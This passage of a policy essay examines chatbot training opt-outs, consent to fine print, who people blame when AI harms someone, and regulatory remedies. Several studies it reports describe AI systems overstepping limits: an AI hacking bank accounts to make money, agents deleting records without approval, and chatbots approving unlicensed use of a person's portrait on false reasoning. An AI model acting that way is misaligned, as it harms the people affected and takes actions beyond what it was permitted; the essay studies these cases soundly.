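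How strongly the verdict deters other companies depends on how much Google actually profited from the practice. Google kept more than four-fifths of the profit if the users' estimate was right, and none of it if the jury was right. Google had argued that an order to stop would "cripple" an analytics service that millions of developers use, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026). That suggests such an order would have constrained Google far more than the damages did.

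In late August 2026 Seeborg let the verdict stand, denying both Google's request for judgment in its favour and the users' request for a new trial, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost," he wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). The court also awarded the users' lawyers $146.8 million in fees, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. That leaves about $3 for each person, including interest up to March but before the lawyers' expenses are deducted. Google appealed on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so neither the users nor their lawyers will be paid until the appeals court has ruled.

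Google had also cited a ruling in which the appeals court cleared Microsoft over similar data collection. According to *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (Drecksler, 2026), Seeborg replied that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading anyone. Google became liable because it offered a setting and described it badly, so a company that collects the same data and offers no setting may be safer. Where no law requires a control, a cautious company might decide not to offer one.

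### What the verdict means for training switches

The closest equivalent in AI would be a chatbot provider that trains on the conversations of people who have refused permission. If the label on the switch plainly promised not to do this, users could argue, as Rodriguez did, that the provider had done what it said it would not do. But they would first have to find out that their conversations were being used. Rodriguez's lawyers used internal emails and a survey that Google had to hand over, and the case took five years to reach a verdict.

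Exceptions to a training switch, such as the one for conversations that a user has rated, are a harder case. The Google jury was not impressed by information that users had to look for, which should worry any company that explains its exceptions only in help pages. Anthropic is better protected because Pandit and colleagues found that its terms also include the exception for feedback. A short sentence about the exception beside the switch would protect a company even more, and would be more useful to users deciding whether to press the thumbs-down button.

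A chatbot user who won such a case could end up with a few dollars, and the model might still contain what it learned from her. Seeborg refused to make Google destroy models and services built with the data, although the jury had found the company liable for collecting it. The FTC has gone further and made companies delete their algorithms, but a user can't obtain that remedy by changing a setting or suing on the FTC's behalf.

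## Do people blame the user who had a choice, and should they?

Courts decide who is liable, but other people also judge who is to blame. If a chatbot repeats something private that a woman typed, her brother may ask why she never turned off training on her chats, and she may ask herself the same question. Psychologists have studied this reaction mostly with contracts that people accept without reading.

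### People doubt the consent but blame the consumer

Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, told 100 people about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and then discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Of the participants who read that the contract was two pages long, 76% thought it reasonable to expect Kevin to read it, compared with 34% of those who read that it was 15 pages. But the two groups blamed him about equally, and 86% of the first and 82% of the second agreed that he had consented to the fee. More than 80% of each group also wanted to ban such hidden fees.

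These answers can be reconciled if anyone who signs without reading takes a gamble and must accept the result, even when reading everything would have been absurd. On that view, the result should not affect what the person agreed to, but in Wilkinson-Ryan's next experiment it affected participants' judgments of exactly that. The 149 participants read about Jill, who buys a car without reading its detailed warranty, which excludes damage from vandalism. Half also learned that someone had scratched the car with a key. On a seven-point scale, agreement that Jill had consented to the exclusion averaged 4.66 without the scratch and 5.55 with it. A similar story about home insurance produced a smaller rise of borderline statistical significance.

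People may also blame non-readers because they imagine they would have read the terms themselves. When asked about a three-page credit card contract, 120 people estimated that they would spend nearly 11 minutes on it, on average, and that the average consumer would spend six. In the browsing records that Bakos and his colleagues studied, the few people who opened a licence agreement spent a median of 29 seconds on it. Wilkinson-Ryan did not test whether the people who most overestimated their own reading also judged non-readers most harshly.

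In another of her experiments, participants read about Ben, who buys something online, clicks "Agree" without opening the privacy policy, and starts receiving several letters a day from lenders because the retailer shares customers' addresses. One group read that sharing was the retailer's default policy. The other read that the retailer had recently made sharing its default. The table shows the average blame that the 212 participants assigned on a seven-point scale.

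| | Blame for Ben | Blame for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing is the default | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| The company recently changed the default | 4.61 | 4.91 |

Ben behaves the same way in both versions. Wilkinson-Ryan's explanation is that people judge a harm by imagining how someone could have prevented it. They take a long-standing policy for granted, while a recent change reminds them that the company could have decided otherwise. The shift was small, and some participants may have thought that Ben was less likely to know about a new policy. If the result holds for chatbots, people would blame Anthropic's users somewhat less than those of a company that had always trained on chats, although both companies now offer the same switch with the same default.

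Where a company puts a rule also affects how people judge it. *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2017) presented a harsh policy either as a term in the contract or as company policy on the website. People were more likely to consider it enforceable and morally defensible when it was in the contract, and the result held in a second sample from the general population. This suggests that users would see an exception to a training switch as more legitimate in the terms of use than on a help page, though few users read either.

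### Why people who have been deceived do not complain

Contract terms can discourage people from complaining even when the seller has lied to them. One scenario in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) is based on a real FTC case. A car salesman tells a buyer that a payment plan has no fees, but the contract the buyer signs charges $2.99 for every payment. Of 57 people without legal training, 84% thought a court would make the buyer pay the fees and 62% thought he had consented. Among 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools, the figures were 51% and 38%. Most people in both groups thought it would not be fair to make him pay, and the groups did not differ significantly on this.

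The researchers then asked 100 other people what they would do in the consumer's position. When the contract disclosed the fee, 73% would pay it and 10% mentioned legal action. When it did not, 15% would pay and 57% mentioned legal action. The salesman told the same lie in both versions and the consumer never read the contract, so the difference in responses came from the disclosure alone.

In a third study of 151 people, the seller's lie had no significant effect on how bound people thought the consumer was, as long as the contract contained the fee. Explaining consumer protection law weakened people's belief that the consumer was bound but did not remove it.

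These participants judged invented people, usually over small sums, and real victims may behave differently. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suspect that even fewer real victims would complain, since people tend to overstate how assertive they would be. The general pattern is fairly secure because two research teams found it with different stories. A clause can therefore protect a provider even if no judge would enforce it. A chatbot user who believes the terms make her responsible for everything will probably never ask a lawyer whether they do.

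The jury that found against Google did not think this way, but the jurors had read internal emails about the setting and could see the company's decisions. The users in that case had also said no, while Kevin, Jill and William had only failed to read something.

### Does thinking about choice make people harsher?

A training switch may change how people judge its users just by reminding them that the users had a choice. *The unanticipated interpersonal and societal consequences of choice* (Savani, Stephens and Markus, 2011) reports five studies on the effects of thinking about choice. One method was to have participants watch a video of a man doing everyday things in a room and press a key either whenever he made a choice or whenever he touched an object. Americans who had been thinking about choice blamed victims more and felt less empathy for disadvantaged people, but thinking about choice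 did not reduce empathy among Indians.

PubMed lists no direct replication of these studies, although it leaves out much of social psychology. Caution is sensible because many experiments from that period that found a small prompt changed people's moral or political views did not replicate in larger samples. The contract experiments are stronger evidence because the choice was part of the case that people were judging.

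Wilkinson-Ryan explains her result about the scratched car partly by the "just world" theory that people want to believe victims deserve what happens to them. The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (2020), a meta-analysis, reports that early experiments consistently found people belittling innocent victims, but that results since the 1980s have been inconsistent, and a few studies have found the opposite.

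People may still blame users in subtler ways. Hafer, Rubel and Drolet (2019), in *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame*, found that few people would say outright that a victim was to blame. But when a victim's story was more threatening to the belief in a just world, people attributed the suffering more to things the victim could control. People could easily do the same with a privacy setting, since "she could have switched it off" is true and need not sound like an accusation.

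### Who gets the blame when an AI system does harm?

When an AI system causes harm, people can also blame the system itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

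In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They later differed in what they did with that fault. In one case, an author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploads it to a chatbot for feedback. The company behind the chatbot trains on the upload, the chatbot reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. Three participants gave identical answers to this case at first, but their final answers differed.

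| | Author | Company | Friend | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant P167, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant P099, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant P033, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

P167 moved all the AI system's fault to the company. P099 scaled up the other three shares proportionally to total 100%. P033 blamed the company less than before and the two individuals more. If each defendant paid only its own share and the friend had no money, the author would collect $30,000 from the company under P033's split and $55,000 under P167's.

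Of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault, 71 (73%) then gave the victim or user a noticeably larger share. In 26 (27%) of the 95 answers where the comparison was possible, the increase was larger than proportional scaling would explain. The 73% figure is the right one if the company should answer for its AI system as it would for an employee or a product, and the 27% figure is right if the AI system should be treated like a bankrupt co-defendant, whose share American law usually spreads proportionally over the others. The comparison with an employee seems better, since a company builds or selects its AI system and profits from it, but has no such control over a co-defendant.

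These jurors worked alone, without lawyers or a judge. Real verdict forms don't list the AI system, so nobody knows how often jurors privately blame it. The experiment also required the shares of fault to add up to 100%, so reducing one party's share always increased another's.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. In their main story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. People gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, a user who ordered the hacking got 87 and the AI system 47. When the AI system chose both the goal and the method, the user still got 49, about the same as a user who had asked it to make money.

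How much people blamed the user also depended on who else was in the story. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped security tests, people judged the user less harshly, even though the new version also mentioned that the user had left the system unsupervised. They judged the AI system about as harshly as before. Describing the AI system as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, cut the user's blame from 50 to 28. These comparisons are between different groups of participants, but the drop is large. Readers may therefore blame a customer more when a news report says "the AI" deleted the customer's files and doesn't mention the company that built it.

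Research on cars is closest to the case of a developer who approves an AI agent's destructive command, because both the person and the machine have made a mistake. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control, and found that when both erred, people blamed the automated system less than the human. However, Nguyen and colleagues point to work by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, so the result depends on what people are comparing.

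### The missing experiment on settings

None of this research shows how much having a setting changes the blame a user gets. No published experiment seems to have compared a user who had a setting with an otherwise identical user who had none.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing this, with a case about a leaked novel. The author's friend uploaded the manuscript without asking, to a company that trains on uploads unless users opt out, and he had not opted out. The researchers wrote the case to imply that the friend and the company were each 45% at fault and the author 10%, and the participants' average came close to that. But we can't tell how much they blamed the friend for not opting out and how much for uploading the manuscript without permission. All participants also read that the company could have asked for explicit consent first.

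Their case about lost data hints at how a permission prompt might affect blame. An AI system deletes a shop's records while fixing another business's website, and participants learned that the company could easily have built in a request for approval. One participant assigned the AI system 65% of the fault because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". That objection would not have applied if the system had asked and the user had clicked yes.

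A proper test would take a single leak and vary only whether the user had no setting, an opt-out she never opened, an opt-out she had seen and ignored, or an opt-in she had accepted. The contract experiments suggest that people would blame her more if she had an unopened opt-out than if she had no setting, and that this would hold even among people who think it unreasonable to expect anyone to find the opt-out.

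### What a warning has to achieve

Even if people do blame a user for not using a setting, they may be wrong to. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discussed a similar problem in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, city officials have to remove hazardous waste from a site near people's homes because leaving it there is dangerous, but moving it will release some harmful dust. The officials fence the site, take care to limit the dust, and warn residents to stay away. A few people are still injured, including one who heard the warning but went to the site out of curiosity.

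Most people think the curious man has a weak complaint. On Scanlon's Value of Choice account, a warning matters because it gives people a valuable opportunity to avoid harm, and the man's complaint is weak because this opportunity, together with the fence and the other precautions, was as much as he could reasonably demand. The more obvious explanation, which Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, is that the man gave up his claim by choosing to take the risk. Scanlon thinks this emphasizes the wrong thing.

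The two explanations give different results when the precautions are poor. If the officials put up one small sign and no fence, a man who read the sign and walked in could still complain that they should have done more. If they did everything reasonable, a resident who was hurt because she forgot the warning may have no claim against them, even though she never decided to take a risk. So the first question is whether the officials did enough, and a person's chance to choose matters as one part of the protection they offered.

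For a training switch, this means asking how good an opportunity it gives and what else the provider has done.

Judging by the British surveys, the warning reaches only a minority of users. If so few residents of a town had heard about the dust, they would not think their officials had done enough. Many people also misunderstand what the switch does. Scanlon points out that a choice is useful to people only if their knowledge and circumstances allow them to choose well.

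Providers do take some precautions, such as Anthropic's filtering of sensitive data, that work without the user, as the fence does. Outsiders can't easily tell how effective these precautions are.

The purpose also matters. Removing the waste protects the same residents the dust endangers, and the waste can't be left in place. Training on chats may improve chatbots for everyone, but the same companies sell their products to businesses without training on those customers' chats, so it is harder to argue that the training is necessary.

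The size of the risk counts in the provider's favour, because dust can ruin someone's lungs while most chats have no detectable effect on a model. An opt-out in a menu is probably enough protection for a request for a pasta recipe, but it does not seem to be enough for a year of conversations about an illness when the switch is on by default and human reviewers read some chats. On Scanlon's account, the same switch can therefore excuse a provider for using some data but not other data.

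Scanlon also thought that choices can matter because of what they express. A present for one's spouse would lose its point if an expert picked it, even if the expert picked better. This explains why some users in Kwesi and colleagues' study understood the training switch and still resented it. They might have been glad to contribute their conversations, but sharing them by default doesn't make the contribution a gift from the user.

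His account gives no measure of "enough", so a provider and its critics will set it at different levels. It also seems to give the resident who forgot and the man who went to look the same claim, though many people think that someone who knowingly took a risk should bear more of the loss than someone who was absent-minded.

### The case for holding people to their choices

People who think informed adults should bear the results of their choices can build on this last point. They can argue that if users kept the benefits of a choice without bearing its costs, other customers would end up paying them. They can also argue that it is disrespectful to treat adults as incapable of deciding what to do with their own data. Most of the people in Malki and colleagues' survey who knew about the training opt-out did not use it. On this view, if they understood the opt-out, they have little to complain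 about, and a rule that overrode their decision would need a good reason.

The argument is much weaker for people who did not know. Wilkinson-Ryan sets out three defences of holding them to terms they never read.

The legal scholar Robert Hillman argues that the opportunity to read terms is enough to bind people, because they are also bound by criminal laws they have never read. However, most criminal law, such as the law against murder, matches what people already believe is wrong, but hardly anyone would guess that rating an answer can let the provider use the whole conversation for training.

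Karl Llewellyn argued that people who sign a form give "blanket assent" to its terms, and Randy Barnett argued that a person can agree to be bound without knowing the details, much as someone can agree to be surprised. Both set limits on this consent, and Llewellyn excluded unreasonable terms and any that undermine the deal the person thought she was making. So even on this view, after a user clicks to accept a chatbot's terms, someone still has to ask whether it is reasonable for those terms to allow training on her health questions.

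The remaining defence is that competition for the few careful readers protects everyone else, but Bakos and his colleagues found far too few readers for this to work.

Holding informed people to their choices is therefore defensible, but few chatbot users are informed. Most providers could do more to inform them by showing everyone the choice once. A provider that decides not to can hardly treat users as if they had seen it.

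### The person nearest the machine

The argument about information does not cover people who knew the risk and were supposed to prevent it, such as the developer who clicks "approve" on an agent's command. They can end up as moral crumple zones. Elish, an anthropologist, took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

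One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft and stalled it. Accounts of the crash concentrated on their errors. But automation had done the flying for most of their working lives, so they had little practice at flying by hand when they suddenly had to.

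The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 follows the same pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her while its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber, which supervised its operators poorly and turned off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

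The case also shows the limits of Elish's idea. Vasquez was not doing her job, so she deserved some of the blame. A person is in a moral crumple zone when she takes more blame than her real power to prevent the harm justifies. Vasquez could have braked if she had been watching. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber knew this when it designed the job.

The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. When most testers approve a planted dangerous command, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, any one tester's failure is better explained by the task than by anything about that person. Blame could plausibly keep people from getting careless when they have a few readable requests to review, but that is much less plausible when they have dozens.

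A training switch fits the idea less well, because the user is not operating anything and is not present when the company trains its model. She is also often the person harmed. When she is, people who blame her are blaming a victim for not protecting herself, which is closer to the experiments on Kevin and Jill.

### Do individual choices displace rules for companies?

Blaming users could also have political effects. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made the general argument in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). "I-frame" policies try to help individuals act better within the existing system, while "s-frame" policies change the system through laws, taxes and regulation. Chater and Loewenstein had both worked on i-frame policies and concluded that their effects were usually disappointing. They also claimed that these policies draw attention and support away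 from s-frame policies, which suits companies that would rather avoid regulation. One of their examples is the personal carbon footprint, which the oil company BP promoted.

Part of their evidence comes from experiments that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein published in 2019. People were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also support a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. The nudge seemed to offer a solution without the pain of a tax.

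*The Unanticipated Interpersonal and Societal Consequences of Choice* offers similar evidence. In its first three studies, thinking about choice reduced Americans' support for policies that benefit society, such as cutting pollution, and increased their support for individual rights. The doubts about replication apply here too.

User choice may have displaced regulation in US privacy policy, which shifted from the binding code proposed in 1973 to notice and choice. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. But companies lobbied against strict rules throughout, and consumers may never have been keen on them, so this could have happened without any displacement.

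Critics of Chater and Loewenstein, including Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, reply that governments can use both approaches and often do. Some defaults, such as automatic enrolment in pensions, have large effects, and a modest measure is better than none while a stronger one is stuck in parliament. Sunstein's reply is strongest when the control works. A training switch that is off by default would protect nearly everyone, and it would take a rule to make companies adopt it, so a single policy can combine both approaches.

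AI settings have also sometimes increased pressure on companies, as Twitch's opt-out and Google's search history setting did. A control that reveals an unwelcome practice can make people angry enough to demand more, but one that only reassures them may have the effect Chater and Loewenstein describe.

When Hagmann and his colleagues told people how little the green energy nudge would achieve, the nudge no longer reduced support for the carbon tax, and people still liked it. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to publish how many users have switched off training on their chats.

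## What would make a control bind the provider?

Publishing opt-out figures would show how little a training switch does without making it more effective. The failures described so far suggest six conditions for a control that constrains its provider. Its default must protect people who do nothing, and it must cover the practice users object to. Something other than the provider's goodwill must enforce it, and outsiders must be able to check that it works. Users must lose nothing by refusing, and the provider must not be able to quietly reset their choice or remove the control.

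A protective default removes the factors "know" and "act" from the earlier arithmetic, while coverage is a separate factor. Enforcement and outside checks raise the share of refusals that the provider honours, and making refusal free raises the share of people who act. The last condition determines how long the result lasts. Companies or governments have tried each of the six conditions, though mostly outside AI and rarely together.

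### A default that protects people who do nothing

Companies have resisted protective defaults, which require them to persuade users to share data before collecting any. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would by default send Do Not Track, a request that websites not track the visitor. Advertising groups objected that a signal users had not chosen did not reflect their preferences, and Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from that browser. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

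The advertisers were right that a default reflects the browser maker's view as much as the user's, but they accepted silence as agreement when the default favoured them. They could also ignore the signal without consequences, which made it largely ineffective, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians*.

California has since made it a legal duty to obey such signals, and from 1 January 2027 it will also require every browser to offer one. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, forbids companies to develop or maintain a browser without a setting that sends an opt-out signal and is easy for a reasonable person to find and configure. But browsers don't have to ship with the signal on, so users still have to enable it, as Mahoney (2026) explains in *California's Opt Me Out Act* for the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency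 (CalPrivacy).

One switch will replace hundreds of separate opt-outs, which will save users a lot of effort. But the large benefit that Farronato and colleagues estimated depends on the browser prompting every user to choose, and the Californian act lets browser makers put the choice in a menu instead. Google, which makes the most popular browser and earns most of its money from advertising, has little reason to do more.

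### Coverage of the practice people mind

The Californian signal covers only the sale and sharing of personal information, and in state law "sharing" means passing it to other companies to target advertising across different services. A chatbot provider that trains its own model on its users' chats does neither, so a user could send the signal to every website she visits without affecting that training. The act also applies only to browsers, so a chatbot's phone app does not have to offer the setting.

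A provider can also keep its promises and still use or share data in ways they don't cover. Christakis reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that the providers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all promise in some form not to sell users' data. He considers the promises genuine, but they don't tell users which outside reviewers, analytics firms or support contractors can see a conversation. They also don't cover advertising inside the product. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for US adults on the Free and Go plans, with personalisation on by default. If memory is also on, past chats help to select the adverts. A user who has only opted out of training has not opted out of the personalised adverts or the outside access to conversations.

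Lawmakers can widen a control without asking more of users. Many businesses buy information about their customers to add to what the customers gave them, and California law has let them keep the purchased data when someone asks for deletion. From 2027 they will have to delete that too, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). They may keep a short list of people who asked, so that they don't add the same data again with their next purchase. Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already had the broader rule.

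Christakis recommends separate controls for training, product analytics and safety work, and wants a thumbs-down click to stop overriding an opt-out. The change to feedback would help everyone who has opted out. Separate controls would describe the provider's practices more accurately but give people more switches to find, so a user who objects to all reuse of her chats would be better off with a single switch. No switch can control what happens to data after it leaves the provider. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that companies building on someone else's model often cannot see its training data, so they couldn't ask the people whose data was used for consent again even if they wanted to.

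### Enforcement without the provider's goodwill

A provider may obey a control because breaking it is expensive or technically impossible. California's one-stop deletion system is an example of a control that is expensive to break. It applies to data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people who are mostly not their customers. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to send one deletion request to all of the more than 650 registered brokers. Brokers had to start processing the requests in August.

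A broker that fails to delete someone's data owes $200 per request per day, according to the law firm Freshfields. A broker that ignored 10,000 requests would owe $2 million a day. By the second day, it would owe more than the largest fine in CalPrivacy's history, which was close to $3 million, against Federal Express in November 2026.

Enforcement of the browser signal depends much more on investigators. A browser maker that includes the setting is not liable if websites ignore it, and the regulator has to pursue the websites one by one. *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026), a staff presentation to CalPrivacy's board, lists settlements over ignored signals with the retailer Tractor Supply in September 2025 and PlayOn Sports in February 2026. These settlements are few compared with the failures that webXray's audit found. On 4 December 2026,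 CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal consultation on rules that would require businesses to act on the signal before they load any tracking technology used to sell or share data. The rules would address the trackers that most sites start before the visitor can answer.

Technical enforcement is strongest when the data never leaves the user's device. If a woman runs a language model entirely on her own laptop, her questions about her health don't reach any provider, so she doesn't have to trust one to honor a training opt-out. Anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can already do this with a model whose developer allows downloads. With the network off, the developer can't collect her questions even if it wants to.

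Running a model locally is less convenient and gives worse results, because the most capable models are too large for a laptop or phone. An app built around a local model can also send copies of chats elsewhere, and an update can change what it sends. People don't seem to value running models locally much, judging by Kwesi and colleagues' study.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute offers some of the same protection for requests handled by larger models on Apple's servers. The phone encrypts a request and sends it only to a server that can prove cryptographically that it is running software Apple has published for inspection. Apple designed the server to use the data only for that request and to be unable to keep it afterwards. Meta describes similar aims for Private Processing, which handles AI requests in WhatsApp. Both systems depend on the security of the hardware. They also stop the company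 from reading chats to detect abuse, a practice most chatbot providers consider necessary.

### Checks by someone other than the provider

DROP shows why enforcement needs verification, because the brokers themselves supply the deletion figures. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP by late November 2026, with an average of over 200 deletions each. According to earlier figures in CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), 70% of users had had data deleted by at least 100 brokers.

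For each request, a broker reports that it deleted the record, opted the person out of sale, found the record exempt or found nothing. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a blog by a company that sells a privacy app, notes that a broker can truthfully report a deletion and still hold exempt data, backup copies and anything the person gave it directly. The count is also the same whether the broker held one phone number or a full profile.

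Every data broker will have to hire an independent auditor every three years from 2028, and in November CalPrivacy proposed the rules for these audits (Appel (2026), in *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*). An auditor who only reads the broker's own log would add little. The privacy group EPIC (2026) had urged the agency to make auditors verify brokers' conclusions for themselves, citing brokers' "demonstrated inability to accurately self-report".

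Auditing a training switch could be simpler, because one company holds everything. An auditor could pick accounts at random from those that had refused training, and search the files used for the next model for conversations those users had after refusing. If the provider had ignored 1% of refusals, the chance of finding no violation among 300 random accounts would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an auditor tested 300 accounts and found no failures, a failure rate of 1% or more would be unlikely. The main obstacle to this test is that providers remove account details before training, which protects users but hides whose chat is whose. The auditor could instead search for the text of the chats, if the provider supplied the complete training files. No chatbot provider appears to have published the result of such a test.

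### A refusal that costs nothing

In November 2023 Meta gave its European users a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying €9.99 a month, or €12.99 on a phone. Meta had a legal argument for this because four months earlier, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice had written that people who refuse must be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

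Under the Digital Markets Act, very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers need a person's consent before combining their data from different services. They must offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to anyone who refuses. The Commission decided that Meta's paid version without adverts was not such an alternative, and fined the company €200 million in April 2025. The fine covered the period until November 2024, when Meta added a free version with less personalised adverts. In December 2025 the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would offer users a clearer choice between full and limited use of their data.

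Meta's case deserves some sympathy, because a service costs money to run and many newspapers make readers the same offer. But the Commission left Meta free to show adverts to people who refuse, so the service could still earn money. The fine was about half a day of Meta's revenue, so the prospect of further penalties, which can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, probably did more to change the offer.

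California allows a modest penalty for refusing. If a shop's loyalty scheme requires members to let it sell their data, and a member's browser sends the opt-out signal, the shop may ask whether she wants to leave the scheme. If she doesn't confirm, it may ignore the signal for that scheme, according to CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which combines existing rules with proposed changes. Losing a discount is a smaller threat than losing contact with friends on Facebook, and a shopper can go elsewhere. Refusing through Google's old Gemini switch meant losing one's whole chat history, a penalty somewhere between the two.

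### A refusal that lasts

Many refusals expire because the company asks again, the user changes device or the company rewrites the terms. Californian law deals with the first two fairly well. If a business recognises a customer who once sent the opt-out signal, it may not treat a later visit without the signal as consent. The signal also overrides a conflicting setting on the site. The business may point out the conflict and ask for permission, but after a refusal it must wait at least 12 months before asking again.

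The deletion law goes further by making one request permanent. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, brokers must repeat the deletion at least every 45 days and may not sell or share new information about the person unless she asks them to or a legal exemption applies. Without these requirements, a broker could delete a profile and then buy the same information again.

Changes to terms are harder to prevent. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company that quietly or retroactively changes its terms to use data for AI may be acting unfairly or deceptively. Anthropic avoided that problem in 2025 by notifying users and applying its new terms only to new or resumed chats. The warning covers what people have already typed, but a provider that gives notice can still change the default for what they type next.

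For consent to last, a system also has to respect its limits and its withdrawal every time it uses someone's data. Ren (2026) tested this in *Consent as Continuing Governance* by sending ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi a portrait, an invented company's request to use it, and a record of what the person shown had licensed. In some runs the licence covered only a conference programme and the company wanted a skincare advert, or the reverse. In others the person had withdrawn the licence before the company asked.

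When the prompt stated that any use needs a valid authorisation, the systems approved none of the 540 requests that lacked one. When the prompt stated no such rule, they wrote the advertising material for 12 of 75 such requests. ChatGPT accounted for nine of these and added a caveat each time. No system went ahead after an explicit refusal or withdrawal.

Ren also tried an AI-generated portrait that clearly showed the same person, with no licence and a record describing it as AI-generated. Even with the rule stated, the systems approved 13 of 30 requests, wrongly explaining that the picture did not show a real person. Labels meant to protect people from fakes could therefore make it easier to use their faces without permission.

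The experiment is small because every picture showed Ren, who also works on a commercial project for licensing artists' likenesses. The systems approved or rejected requests or wrote advertising briefs, but did not generate pictures. In a real product, someone would have to keep the licence register accurate, include it with every request and state the rule, and the limit would still depend on a model following that rule.

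### Would a "sealed mode" for chatbots combine the conditions?

Christakis proposes that chatbots offer a clearly labelled "Sealed Mode" for health and mental health conversations. By default, the provider would not train on these chats, apart from narrow safety exceptions defined in advance. It would not show adverts there or use the content to target adverts elsewhere. It would delete chats quickly, and keep any personalisation separate from the ordinary chatbot and under the user's control. Staff would see a conversation only in exceptional cases, under criteria that auditors could check, and independent reviewers would examine the access records.

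Unlike the temporary chats providers already offer, Sealed Mode would also limit which staff and systems can use a conversation, while still letting someone with a long illness continue it the next week.

On paper it meets most of the six conditions. Its main weakness is that people have to enter it. A woman who asks in an ordinary chat whether she can combine two medicines would get none of the protection, and neither would someone whose question about a recipe turns into one about an eating disorder. The provider could detect such topics and offer to switch, but that means running a classifier on every chat, and classifiers make mistakes.

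The safety exceptions also matter a great deal, because a provider that can define them broadly could make its promise meaningless. Christakis leaves the form of oversight open, from a company's own declaration to a seal from a data protection authority, but insists on some independent verification. A declaration alone would be close to what users have now.

### Duties that no setting can remove

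All these conditions improve the user's choice, but some laws instead place a duty on the provider that applies whatever the user chooses. American product liability law has long worked this way. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of that law, which judges often follow, a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed a danger out of a product cannot rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

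The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle the same year in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez. A mechanic, Roberto Martinez, tried to mount a tyre on a rim of the wrong size, and it exploded. He had ignored a prominent label on the tyre that warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. He still won, because other manufacturers were already using a safer design for the edge of the tyre.

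Like that label, a permission prompt warns the user of a danger and leaves her to avoid it. Suppose an agent with manual approval destroyed something valuable after its user clicked "yes". Her lawyer could cite Anthropic's experiment as evidence that a safer design, the automated check, was available. The provider could answer that she had refused the safer mode, which would be a stronger defence if that mode was the default.

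The principle may not apply to every AI product. Judges have often treated software as a service, which product liability law does not cover, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims proceed against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old user. Product liability also mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so it offers little to someone whose only complaint is that a company trained on her chats.

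The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm and the destruction of data that the person did not use for work. If an agent deletes the only copy of someone's wedding photos, that person may have a claim.

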